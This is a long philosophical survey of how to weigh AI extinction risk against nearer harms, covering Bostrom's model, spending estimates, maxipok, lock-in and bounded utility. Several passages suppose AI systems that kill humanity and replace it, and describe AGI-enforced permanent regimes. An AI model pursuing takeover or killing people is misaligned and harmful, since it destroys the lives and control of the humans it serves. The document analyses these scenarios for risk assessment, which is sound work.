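Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, fears that policymakers will use the paper as a reason to rush. He complains that restricting it to existing people lets Bostrom deny responsibility for its conclusions by saying he was only following one perspective to see where it led. This is a little unfair, since the paper's subtitle includes "Existing People" and philosophers often work out what follows from a premise they don't fully accept. But Bostrom does state some of his conclusions, including the surgery analogy, without repeating that restriction.

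The objection about preferences is stronger. Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but existing people, including Häggström, also care about what happens to future generations. Häggström expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and wouldn't accept even 1%. That is a guess, but if he is right, the threshold would be far below 97% even if only existing people counted, as long as their preferences were taken into account.

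He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient chooses an operation for themselves, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everybody. A ranking by expected loss doesn't account for who agreed to the risk.

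### Why Bostrom's two answers differ

In 2003, Bostrom calculated that a gain of 1 percentage point in the chance of a flourishing galactic civilisation was worth 10 million years of delay. In his 2026 model, a 1-point cut in the risk of extinction is worth about five months of delay, or about 15 months at the actual death rate. He used the same method both times, and the results don't contradict each other.

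The loss from waiting a year changed. A year is a billionth of what is at stake for a civilisation that would last 1 billion years, but for the people now alive, a year's wait means that one in 40 of them dies in the model, and roughly one in 130 in reality. Bostrom cites the 2003 result in a footnote as an example of the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist, and leaves a new analysis from that perspective to future work.

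On the 2026 premises, a ranking of AI hazards must also include delay. A year's delay would result in 62 million deaths, far more than the certain harm in the three-hazard example and equal to the expected deaths from a 0.8% chance of extinction. But delay belongs in the ranking only if superintelligence would soon prevent most deaths, which Bostrom assumes without trying to prove.

### How much present lives can justify

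People who count only the living can still favor heavy spending on AI safety if the chance of disaster is not tiny. Shulman and Thornley base their $400 billion package for the United States on Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk per century, or 1.85% per decade. If such a catastrophe killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

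They assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of this risk, though their best guess is 0.5 points. With the best guess, a standard value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, compared with 1.6 times on their cautious assumptions. If the risk were one in a million, removing all of it would save an expected 330 American lives, worth about $3.9 billion, or 1% of the cost of the package.

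Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the astronomical one partly because a government that followed the astronomical one, treating the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and it would soon lose its voters' support.

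They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Safer laboratories would halve one chance and early detection would halve the other. Either measure alone would cut the 1% total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would cut it by only another quarter of a point. Refuges are an exception, since they would save few people now alive but might let survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for them by drawing on people's willingness to help future generations. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

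Jones begins with a similar calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. In his central result, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. This assumes that half of a 1% risk can be removed, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them. Gilson (2026) reports his practical conclusion as spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

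In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other central assumptions stay the same. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly, and the tournament specialists' 3% is about 0.4%. In the model, the best amount is zero at the superforecasters' estimate and about 5% of GDP at the specialists'.

However, the model probably underestimates how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. On its central assumptions, $1 billion removes about 1/90,000 of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that well-chosen spending on that scale would remove 1/100, nearly 900 times as much. If their figure is close to right, some spending is worthwhile even on the superforecasters' estimate.

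Adding one future generation of the same size as the present one raises Jones's optimal spending on safety from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. This increase is large, but far smaller than the changes in the three-hazard example, because each further percentage point of GDP reduces risk less than the one before.

### Would the future be good?

In the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether the future would be good on balance. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, by Mogensen, recounts that Parfit weighed future love and joy against future suffering and leaned towards yes, without settling the matter.

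Some evidence supports Parfit. *Axiological Cluelessness* cites rising life expectancy, falling child deaths from infectious disease, and the gradual extension of moral concern from the tribe to all of humanity. But these trends cover a few centuries or millennia, so they provide little evidence about the next million years.

Torres describes pessimists such as Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that life swings between need and boredom and has no positive value. Others base their pessimism on facts that could have been different, such as the 712 million people in extreme poverty, or on the damage humans do to other species. The forum post *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* adds that wild animals probably have bad lives on average, and that humans plausibly improve matters by reducing the number of these animals. If so, an AI that killed every human and spared the wildlife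 would leave more suffering behind than one that destroyed all life. Most people would find that hard to accept, but perhaps only because they aren't used to thinking about the welfare of wild animals.

If the future is big enough, a slight lean towards expecting it to be good or bad decides the ranking. Suppose the future will hold 10^16 lives, either all about as good as present lives or all equally bad. Someone who is 51% confident that they will be good expects a net 200 trillion good lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 200 million and ranks first. For someone who is 49% confident, the same chance is an expected gain of 200 million. The deaths of 8 billion people barely affect either figure. Nobody can judge the next billion years to within 2 percentage points, so anyone who ranks hazards in this way should have little confidence in the result. They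 also have a strong reason to work on improving the future as well as on whether humanity survives.

Pessimism about the future does not usually lead people to welcome extinction by AI. Torres reports that almost everyone who thinks a world without humans would be better than the present one accepts only voluntary means, such as having no children, and considers mass killing very bad. These people therefore agree with most others that AI must not kill everyone.

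### If AI systems outlive humanity

An asteroid impact that killed everyone might leave nobody to have a future, but an AI that killed everyone would probably still exist and might build a civilisation. If the minds in that civilisation were conscious and had good lives, those lives would count on the total view, so less value would be lost if AI caused extinction than if an asteroid did.

Some well-known definitions of humanity extend beyond our species. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On such definitions, a superintelligence that replaced us might not count as causing human extinction, although 8 billion people would have died. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must avoid extinction while one hopes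 a new species will replace ours and the other finds the idea repugnant.

If AI successors would realise a share a of the value that humanity's future would have had, the loss on the total view is

8 billion + (1 − a) × future lives.

If a is 90% and there would be 10^16 future lives, the loss from extinction by an asteroid is ten times the loss from extinction by AI, so AI extinction would have to be ten times as likely to rank equally. But a one-in-a-million chance of AI extinction would still have an expected loss of 1 billion lives, 1,000 times the certain harm. The expected loss would fall below the certain harm only if a exceeded 99.99%.

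The share of the future's value that AI successors preserve could exceed 100%. If humans would have stayed on Earth but AI systems would fill the galaxy with happy minds, the formula treats replacement as a gain. Supporters of the total view can't easily object, because they hold that well-being matters equally whoever has it. One reply is that humanity has a value of its own. Mogensen mentions philosophers who think we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, successors make no difference, and AI and the asteroid each count as 8 billion deaths.

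The more practical doubt is whether the successors' lives would have any value. An AI might pursue its goals without feeling anything, in which case a is zero. For most of the analysis, Torres considers a superintelligence with no moral value, the kind many people who worry about AI have in mind. A 10% chance that AI successors would live as well as humans, and in equal numbers, would reduce the expected future loss by only a tenth. If there were also a 10% chance that their lives would be as bad as human lives are good, the two possibilities would cancel out, and extinction by AI would again be as bad as extinction by asteroid.

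## If the stakes are astronomical, should preventing existential catastrophe come before everything else?

The value of humanity's survival depends on how good its future would be, and people may be able to change that as well as the odds of surviving. Bostrom's maxipok rule concentrates on the odds, telling anyone pursuing the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls this at best a rule of thumb, but he was less guarded in 2003, when he wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being.

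William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the maxipok rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They agree with Bostrom that the far future matters most and that the stakes are astronomical, but they don't think the rule follows from these claims.

### Why a vast future is not enough

A vast future multiplies the value of any lasting improvement. If 10^16 people are going to live, raising humanity's chance of survival by 1 percentage point is worth 100 trillion lives, and so is permanently making the future 1% better. If the number is 10^52 instead, both are worth more, but they are still worth the same amount.

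Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) puts this in a simple model, in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century times the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes an illustration in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future would on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one, so the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

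These numbers are only illustrative, and the factor of 36 compares only the sizes of the two problems, without accounting for how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill thinks improving the future is the more neglected problem, but he grants that nobody knows how tractable it is, and he calls this the strongest argument against his view.

Beckstead raised a similar objection to Bostrom in 2013. Bostrom replied that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In their precise version, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can move the outcome into the gap between these groups. If that is right, the only way to improve the far future is to make a future in the good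 group more likely.

Even then, maxipok needs two further assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi consider fairly innocuous. People must be able to change the chance of catastrophe meaningfully, and differences in value within each group of futures must be very small compared with the gap between the groups. These assumptions are reasonable if the risk is 20%, but much less so if it is tiny. Suppose all surviving futures are between 98% and 100% as good as the best. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top is worth 2% of the future, a tenth of the gain from removing a 20% risk but 20,000 times the gain from removing a one-in-a-million risk. The less likely extinction is, the more alike the surviving futures must be for maxipok to hold.

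### The world-government case

MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts and P₁ the chance if they do. Let K₀ and K₁ be the expected values of the future in those two cases, provided there is no catastrophe. If a catastrophe scores zero, the gain from acting is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Someone who follows maxipok looks only at the first.

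Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the gain is

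(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Forming the government therefore loses 4% of the value of the future, even though it removes the extinction risk. With 10^16 future lives at stake, that is equivalent to losing 400 trillion lives.

MacAskill and Assadi chose these numbers, and the answer changes if the government removes a risk of more than 5%. A government strong enough to stop every terrorist group would probably reduce other dangers too. Removing all of the 1-in-6 existential risk that Ord estimates would be worth far more than the 5% loss. So the example proves that preventing extinction can in principle do more harm than good, but it is weaker evidence that real governments will face such a choice.

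### Would all surviving futures be about equally good?

Bostrom gave one reason to expect this when he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve something like 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might find out what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Society could then turn out in many different ways, depending on what this one person happened to want.

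They also consider an economic argument for convergence. People tire of luxuries faster than they tire of doing good, so the richer they become, the larger the share of their money that should go to good causes. Suppose spending x units on yourself gives a satisfaction of ln x (the natural logarithm), and each unit spent on good causes gives 0.001. One more unit spent on yourself adds about 1/x, which falls below 0.001 once x passes 1,000, so you would spend 1,000 units on yourself and the rest on good causes. If you had 1 million units, 99.9% of your wealth would go to good causes, even though your moral motive was weak.

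However, some selfish desires have no natural limit. Someone might want to collect as many star systems as possible, or many people might each want to be the richest of all. Moral motives can also be mistaken, and someone might sincerely spend a galaxy's resources on temples to a favourite god. One reader of the paper answered that people who want to do whatever is right, without a fixed idea of what that is, should come to agree as they share evidence. That seems plausible, but someone devoted to chickens and someone devoted to cows could agree on every fact and still want to spend the money differently. Convergence therefore depends on open-minded people having most of the power, which people alive today might influence.

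A second defence is that a nearly perfect future may be easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of 100 billion people who are free, at peace and wonderfully happy. They admit that common sense suggests this is close to as good as things can get, and that they wouldn't accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. If value has an upper limit near that level, most decent futures will come close to it. For this defence to work, though, the limit has to be low enough for most surviving societies to approach, and high enough that the present world is still far below it. Even with an upper limit on how good a future can be, twice as much suffering still seems about twice as bad, so improving a terrible future could matter a great deal.

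### Could everything except the best be nearly worthless?

The third defence instead supposes that the best futures are very hard to reach. Perhaps one product yields thousands of times more value from the same energy and matter than the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi call this product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. A future in which civilisation makes valorium would then be so good that any other would be almost worthless by comparison.

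Even if nearly all possible arrangements of matter have no value, it doesn't follow that anything short of the best future is probably worthless. That depends on what future people are likely to make. MacAskill and Assadi point out that nearly all arrangements of matter also fail to be a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But a factor of two is far below the roughly 1,000 that MacAskill and Assadi think this defence requires. Studies of the senses find that perceived intensity rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, so doubling a light's intensity doesn't make it look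 twice as bright. Even if this is true within each kind of pleasure, some kinds, such as holding a newborn child, may still be vastly better than others.

They also propose a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience physically possible, followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option is treating the best possible experience as less than 1,200 times as good as the best moments people have now. Most readers will probably choose the first. But they may be unable to imagine how good the best possible experience would be, because evolution had little reason to give humans extreme joy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time,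 which may be why agony comes more easily than bliss. Minds designed for happiness might not have this limitation. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right.

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide up the future. Suppose the groups that make valorium control 30% of all resources, and resources used for anything else produce a thousandth as much value. The future is then worth about 30% of the maximum, in the middle of the gap that should be empty if Dichotomy is true. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, raising those groups' share from 30% to 31% is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by 2.7 percentage points.

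This objection is strongest if there are only a few groups. The reader who expected open-minded people to agree also pointed out that if thousands of independent societies divide space between them, their differences will average out, and the total will be about the same whatever happens to any one society. Preventing extinction before the division would again be the main way to affect the total. But a rule that applied to every society, such as one about who may claim a star system or whether digital minds have rights, could change the average.

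MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows which of these pictures is right. Someone who gives some weight to outcomes falling into two sharp groups and some to a smooth range of outcomes should expect a mixture of the two, which includes many outcomes in the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, it could dominate the average even if it is unlikely. Suppose you are 90% confident that the best use of resources is worth 10 times as much as an ordinary one, and 10% confident that it is worth 1,000 times as much. The less likely theory contributes 100 of the expected 109. But then a 1% chance that the best use is worth 100,000 times as much would contribute another 1,000, and more extreme theories would contribute even more. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method is wrong. It does seem like a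 reason to distrust the method, although the original argument for astronomical stakes also relies on unlikely but enormous futures.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some defenders of maxipok think MacAskill and Assadi judge it by the wrong standard. One argued that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. On this view, the world-government case is an exception and Dichotomy doesn't have to be exactly right. It would be enough if most permanent mistakes reduced the future's value by more than 90%, because those would count as existential catastrophes.

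The critic also complained that showing that better actions exist doesn't show people how to find them. Another practical advantage of maxipok is that rivals can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to risk ending the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should guide it.

This defence supports a modest version of maxipok. A charity with little time for research might well do better by working on extinction than by guessing which constitution would be best in a million years. But the defence doesn't show that existential risk should come before everything else, and maxipok is a bad guide precisely when safety and freedom conflict.

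The answer also depends on which losses are drastic enough to count as existential catastrophes. A permanent 5% loss presumably doesn't count and a 95% loss does, but it is unclear where the line falls. Defenders can protect maxipok by counting smaller losses as catastrophes, but the more they do so, the less the rule concerns extinction in particular.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A 1% chance of extinction would easily qualify, but a one-in-a-million chance wouldn't, because eliminating it would improve the expected value by only 0.0001%. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, stresses that this doesn't make preventing existential catastrophe any less valuable.

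### Do other changes fade?

Another defence of maxipok does not assume Dichotomy. Extinction is permanent, but perhaps every other effect of present decisions will eventually disappear, as empires, laws and religions do. Dynastic struggles in ancient Egypt have had no obvious effect on how well people live now, and the futures in these calculations are thousands of times longer than the time since then.

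A loss that lasts long enough can reverse the ranking. In the world-government case, the 5% loss outweighs the 1% gain in survival only if the loss lasts for more than a fifth of the expected future. If humanity can expect to last 10,000 centuries of equal value, authoritarian rule would have to continue for over 2,000 of them, and no human institution has lasted even 100.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the past is a poor guide here. Past regimes changed because rulers died, children rejected their parents' values, and new technology or foreign armies upset the old order. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, might remove these causes of change. The result would be lock-in, in which some arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent.

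One way this could happen is through a constitution enforced by AI. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand and uphold the constitution, and give it authority over the police and army, which by then might be largely robotic. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack would destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, officials could reload the original and check that the working copies still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rulers might also extend their own lives indefinitely, or design later generations to share their values.

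A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and then 40. Space settlement could produce lock-in even without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

These mechanisms seem possible, but nobody has built such institutions, so calling them permanent is a very strong claim. An AGI that keeps learning might reinterpret its constitution, as judges do, and reloading the original copy would help only if that copy could make sense of a changed world. MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but they don't derive this from a model.

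MacAskill has a better reply to people who think that only extinction has lasting effects. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so calling a takeover a disaster for the far future means predicting that this civilisation would be worse than a human one for a very long time. Anyone who predicts this can't consistently refuse to predict whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a democracy. If we can't predict how good a civilisation would be, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation survives, which gives little reason to work on preventing AI takeover.

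If humans went extinct, other civilisations might take our place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth if most other mammals survived, and he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at around 50%. He suggests that if these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less. In the three-hazard example with 10^16 future lives, this would lower extinction's expected loss from 10 billion lives to 2.5 billion, which is still 2,500 times the certain harm.

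The forum post *Beyond Maxipok* takes a position between Bostrom's and MacAskill's. It supports a version of the two-group picture, arguing that a great future requires many correct decisions and that a civilisation is very unlikely to get them all right by luck. A civilisation with a reliable way of making decisions would probably get nearly all of them right, so the great futures should be about equally good. Most effects of present actions become impossible to predict within about 1,000 years, but a good system of collective decision-making could last, because it would be used to preserve and improve itself.

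That gives people today a goal besides avoiding catastrophe. *Beyond Maxipok* advises against building such a system yet, since nobody knows what it must include and a flawed version could last just as long. Encouraging honesty, cooperation and truth-seeking is safer. The post is sceptical of most other attempts at lasting influence, because they might prevent later generations from reconsidering. MacAskill and Assadi share some of this caution. Their proposals include treaties that expire unless renewed and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

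### What lock-in does to a ranking of AI hazards

If some losses short of extinction are permanent, a ranking should score them the same way as extinction, by multiplying the hazard's probability by the share of the future's value it would destroy and by the size of the future. The table uses 10^16 future lives and adds two invented forms of lock-in to the original three hazards. It also includes extinction at a probability of 1%.

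| Hazard | Probability | Share of the future lost | Expected loss (life-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | All | 100 trillion |
| Permanent AI-backed dictatorship | 1% | 5% | 5 trillion |
| Permanently entrenched bad values | 0.1% | 1% | 100 billion |
| Extinction | 1 in a million | All | 10 billion |
| Certain harm with no lasting effect | 100% | None | 1 million |
| Disaster with no lasting effect | 2% | None | 200,000 |

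Both forms of lock-in outrank extinction if the probability of extinction is one in a million, but neither does if it is 1%. Lock-in ties with extinction when the probability of lock-in times the share lost equals the probability of extinction. The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, so someone who ranks extinction first by multiplying a tiny probability by a vast future can't use that size to rank it above lock-in.

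Some kinds of lock-in could be worse than extinction. If entrenched values led to a future with as much suffering as a good future would have happiness, the loss would be 200% of the good future's value, so this outcome would have the same expected loss as extinction at half the probability. A permanent legal system that lets owners mistreat conscious digital minds could lead to such a future.

A fraud epidemic or a wave of unemployment with no lasting effect might be very bad for a generation and still score only a ten-thousandth as much as the one-in-a-million chance of extinction. But if the harm were certain and Beckstead's "ripple effects" permanently lowered the value of the future by just one part in a million, it would match that extinction risk.

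Among the hazards that experts have rated, power concentration is the most obvious candidate for lock-in. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If 1 in 100 of those catastrophes became permanent and destroyed 5% of the future's value, the expected loss would be 0.009% of that value. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI over the same period at about 0.024%, so extinction would still rank first, but by a factor of less than three. Power concentration would overtake it if more than about 1 in 37 of the catastrophes were permanent, or about 1 in 5 using the tournament specialists' higher estimate for extinction. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how many would be permanent.

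## Does limiting how much an outcome can count remove extinction from first place?

The astronomical-stakes argument assumes that value adds up without limit, so that 10^16 good lives are worth 10^16 times as much as one. Someone who rejects this can instead use bounded utility, a measure that puts a finite limit on how much value any outcome can have. Limiting the loss from each hazard stops a tiny chance of extinction from outranking a certain harm, but limiting the total value of the world can put extinction further ahead.

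### The devil's 50,000 trades

Imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. If you accept, he offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and he keeps making offers, each multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them your ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

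Beckstead and Thomas use this story to show that every theory for comparing gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure gain, however good, and any probability, however tiny, that probability of some large enough gain is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point a slight drop in the probability of a prize matters so much that no increase in its size can make up for it.
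- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

These three options are the only ones. If a bigger prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, a series of such trades leads from a certain prize to a much larger one with as small a probability as you like. Transitivity then makes the last gamble better than the certain prize, which is recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, so they concentrate on the other two options.

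Whether expected-value maximisation is reckless depends on whether value has a limit. If value has no limit, then for any sure gain worth v and any probability p above zero, some outcome is worth more than v / p. A chance p of that outcome has an expected value above v, so the theory is reckless.

Now suppose that nothing can be worth more than M. Once your ticket's prize is worth over 99.9% of M, trading it for the devil's next ticket would lower your expected value, even if the new prize were worth the full M, because the new ticket is only 0.999 times as likely to win. A theory with this limit is therefore timid.

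### Wilkinson's case for recklessness

Philosophers have rejected recklessness, also called fanaticism, much more often than they have defended it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defends it without assuming expected-value theory. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps 1 chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition is against funding it, but he doesn't trust intuitions about tiny probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1 million.

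One of his arguments is about scale. Someone might think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 1,000 people for sure, but that the same chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for sure. If the numbers of people in the second comparison are multiplied by 1,000, this person can no longer prefer the long shot, even though only the scale has changed. To avoid this, the person could refuse the long shot however small the sure gain is. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that any gain at the higher one, however small, is at least as good as any gain at the lower one, however large.

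Someone who believes in bounded value can accept the first result. If value has a limit, saving 1,000 times as many people isn't always 1,000 times as good, so the gambles don't have the same structure. Wilkinson replies that each identical life should add the same amount of value, but people who believe in bounded value already reject that claim.

His other main argument is harder to answer. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of any gain, however large, is no better than a sure gain of 1 million lives. Suppose also that you are very unsure how much good happened in the ancient Indus Valley, with plausible totals spread over a trillion lives or more. Adding 1 million lives for sure then hardly changes the chance that history as a whole reaches any given total. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast gain can raise that chance by more, whichever total you pick. Under stochastic dominance, a widely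 accepted principle, an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, so the long shot is now better. But if archaeologists discovered exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, the long shot would again be no better, whatever they found. You would therefore have to choose the long shot today while knowing that the research would change your mind.

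### Russell's reply

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that reckless people have the same problem. Recklessness allows gambles like the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, so the game is better than any prize it can pay. If there are two independent games, and the second pays slightly more than the first for each number of flips, then the second is better by stochastic dominance. Yet once you learn what the second has paid, you will wish you had the first, whatever the result. The principle behind the Indus Valley argument, that you shouldn't prefer an option if you would stop preferring it whatever you learned, therefore rules out recklessness.

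Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity on similar grounds, since it makes choices depend on distant galaxies that nobody can affect. Russell answers with three games. W is the St Petersburg game, and X and Y have the same odds but each pays one life less, so W is better than either. If distant lives never matter, then W here and a copy in a distant galaxy that pays the same prize must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y can be linked by an extra coin, so that on heads X pays 1 life and Y pays twice W's prize minus 1, and on tails they swap. Each game still has the right odds, and together they always pay exactly twice W's prize. The first pair would then have to be better than a pair that always pays the same total.

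These contradictions depend on gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Russell finds that weaker principles, some limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, are consistent with recklessness and can still support it. But he sees little reason to trust these weaker principles when the general ideas behind them fail. He thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the available views.

Recklessness also makes infinite value hard to ignore. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain is better than a sure thing, a tiny chance of an infinite gain is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible and must choose between building a utopia and researching how to create infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research and never stop. This is a good reason to look for a plausible limit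 on how much an outcome can count, but the limit could take several forms.

### A cap on the loss from one hazard

The simplest limit is a cap on how much any single outcome of a hazard can count. By the break-even rule, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction can outrank the certain harm only if the cap exceeds 1 trillion life-equivalents. A cap just below that still allows the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive to count in full, plus the loss of a future worth almost 124 times as much. Someone could put that much weight on later generations and still rank the certain harm first.

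If extinction has a 1% probability, it ranks first unless the cap is below 100 million deaths. A cap that low would treat killing everyone as no worse than killing 100 million people, which hardly anyone believes. The cap would have to be below about 260 million at the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and below 33 million at the specialists' 3%. The top category in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which starts at 1 million deaths, works like an even lower cap. So a cap can remove extinction from first place when extinction is very unlikely, but at the probabilities many experts give, the cap would have to ignore most of the people now alive.

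The effect of a cap on single events also depends on how events are divided. With a cap of 100 million deaths, a war that kills 1 billion people counts the same as one that kills 100 million, but ten separate wars that each kill 100 million together count ten times as much.

It may be better to limit only the part of the loss that concerns the future. Russell describes a model that adds two bounded amounts, one for value nearby and one for value far away. A similar model could separate people alive now from everyone who comes later. A threat to present people would then matter just as much however many others there might be. The drawback is that once the future is good enough, no further improvement to it could make up for a large loss in the present.

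A cap on value may not stop extinction from ranking first for someone who is unsure that value has a limit. Suppose they are 99% confident in a cap of 100 billion life-equivalents and give 1% to a theory on which all 10^16 future lives count in full. If they weight each theory by their confidence in it, and a present death counts the same on both, the second theory alone gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction an expected loss of 100 million lives, which is 100 times the certain harm. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility will be reckless if they have any confidence in a reckless theory. They note that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for example by acting on whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

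### A limit on the value of the world

A limit on the world's total value affects the ranking very differently. Suppose that a world with N good lives has a value of

V = 1 − exp(−N/k),

where exp(−x) is a quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows. V is 0 when there are no lives, reaches 0.63 when N equals k, and approaches 1 without ever getting there.

The following calculation is an original illustration with invented numbers. Let k be 10^11, and suppose there will be 10^12 future lives, including those of people now alive. Count the certain harm as the loss of 1 million of those lives and the disaster as the loss of 10 million.

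| Hazard | Expected loss if value is linear (lives) | Expected loss if value is bounded (trillionths of the maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain harm | 1,000,000 | 454 |
| Disaster, 2% | 200,000 | 91 |
| Extinction, 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If value is linear, the extinction risk and the certain loss of 1 million lives have the same expected loss. With the bound, the expected loss from extinction is about 2,200 times larger. This is because a world with a trillion future lives is at 99.995% of its maximum value, so losing 1 million of them barely lowers it, while extinction would remove all of it. If there were 2 trillion future lives, the ratio would be about 49 million, compared with 2 if value were linear.

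This is because timid people, as in the devil's trades, refuse even a slight drop in the probability of a good enough prize, and a risk of extinction is such a drop. More generally, if each extra life adds less value than the one before, losing everyone is worse, relative to losing a few people, than it would be if every life added the same value.

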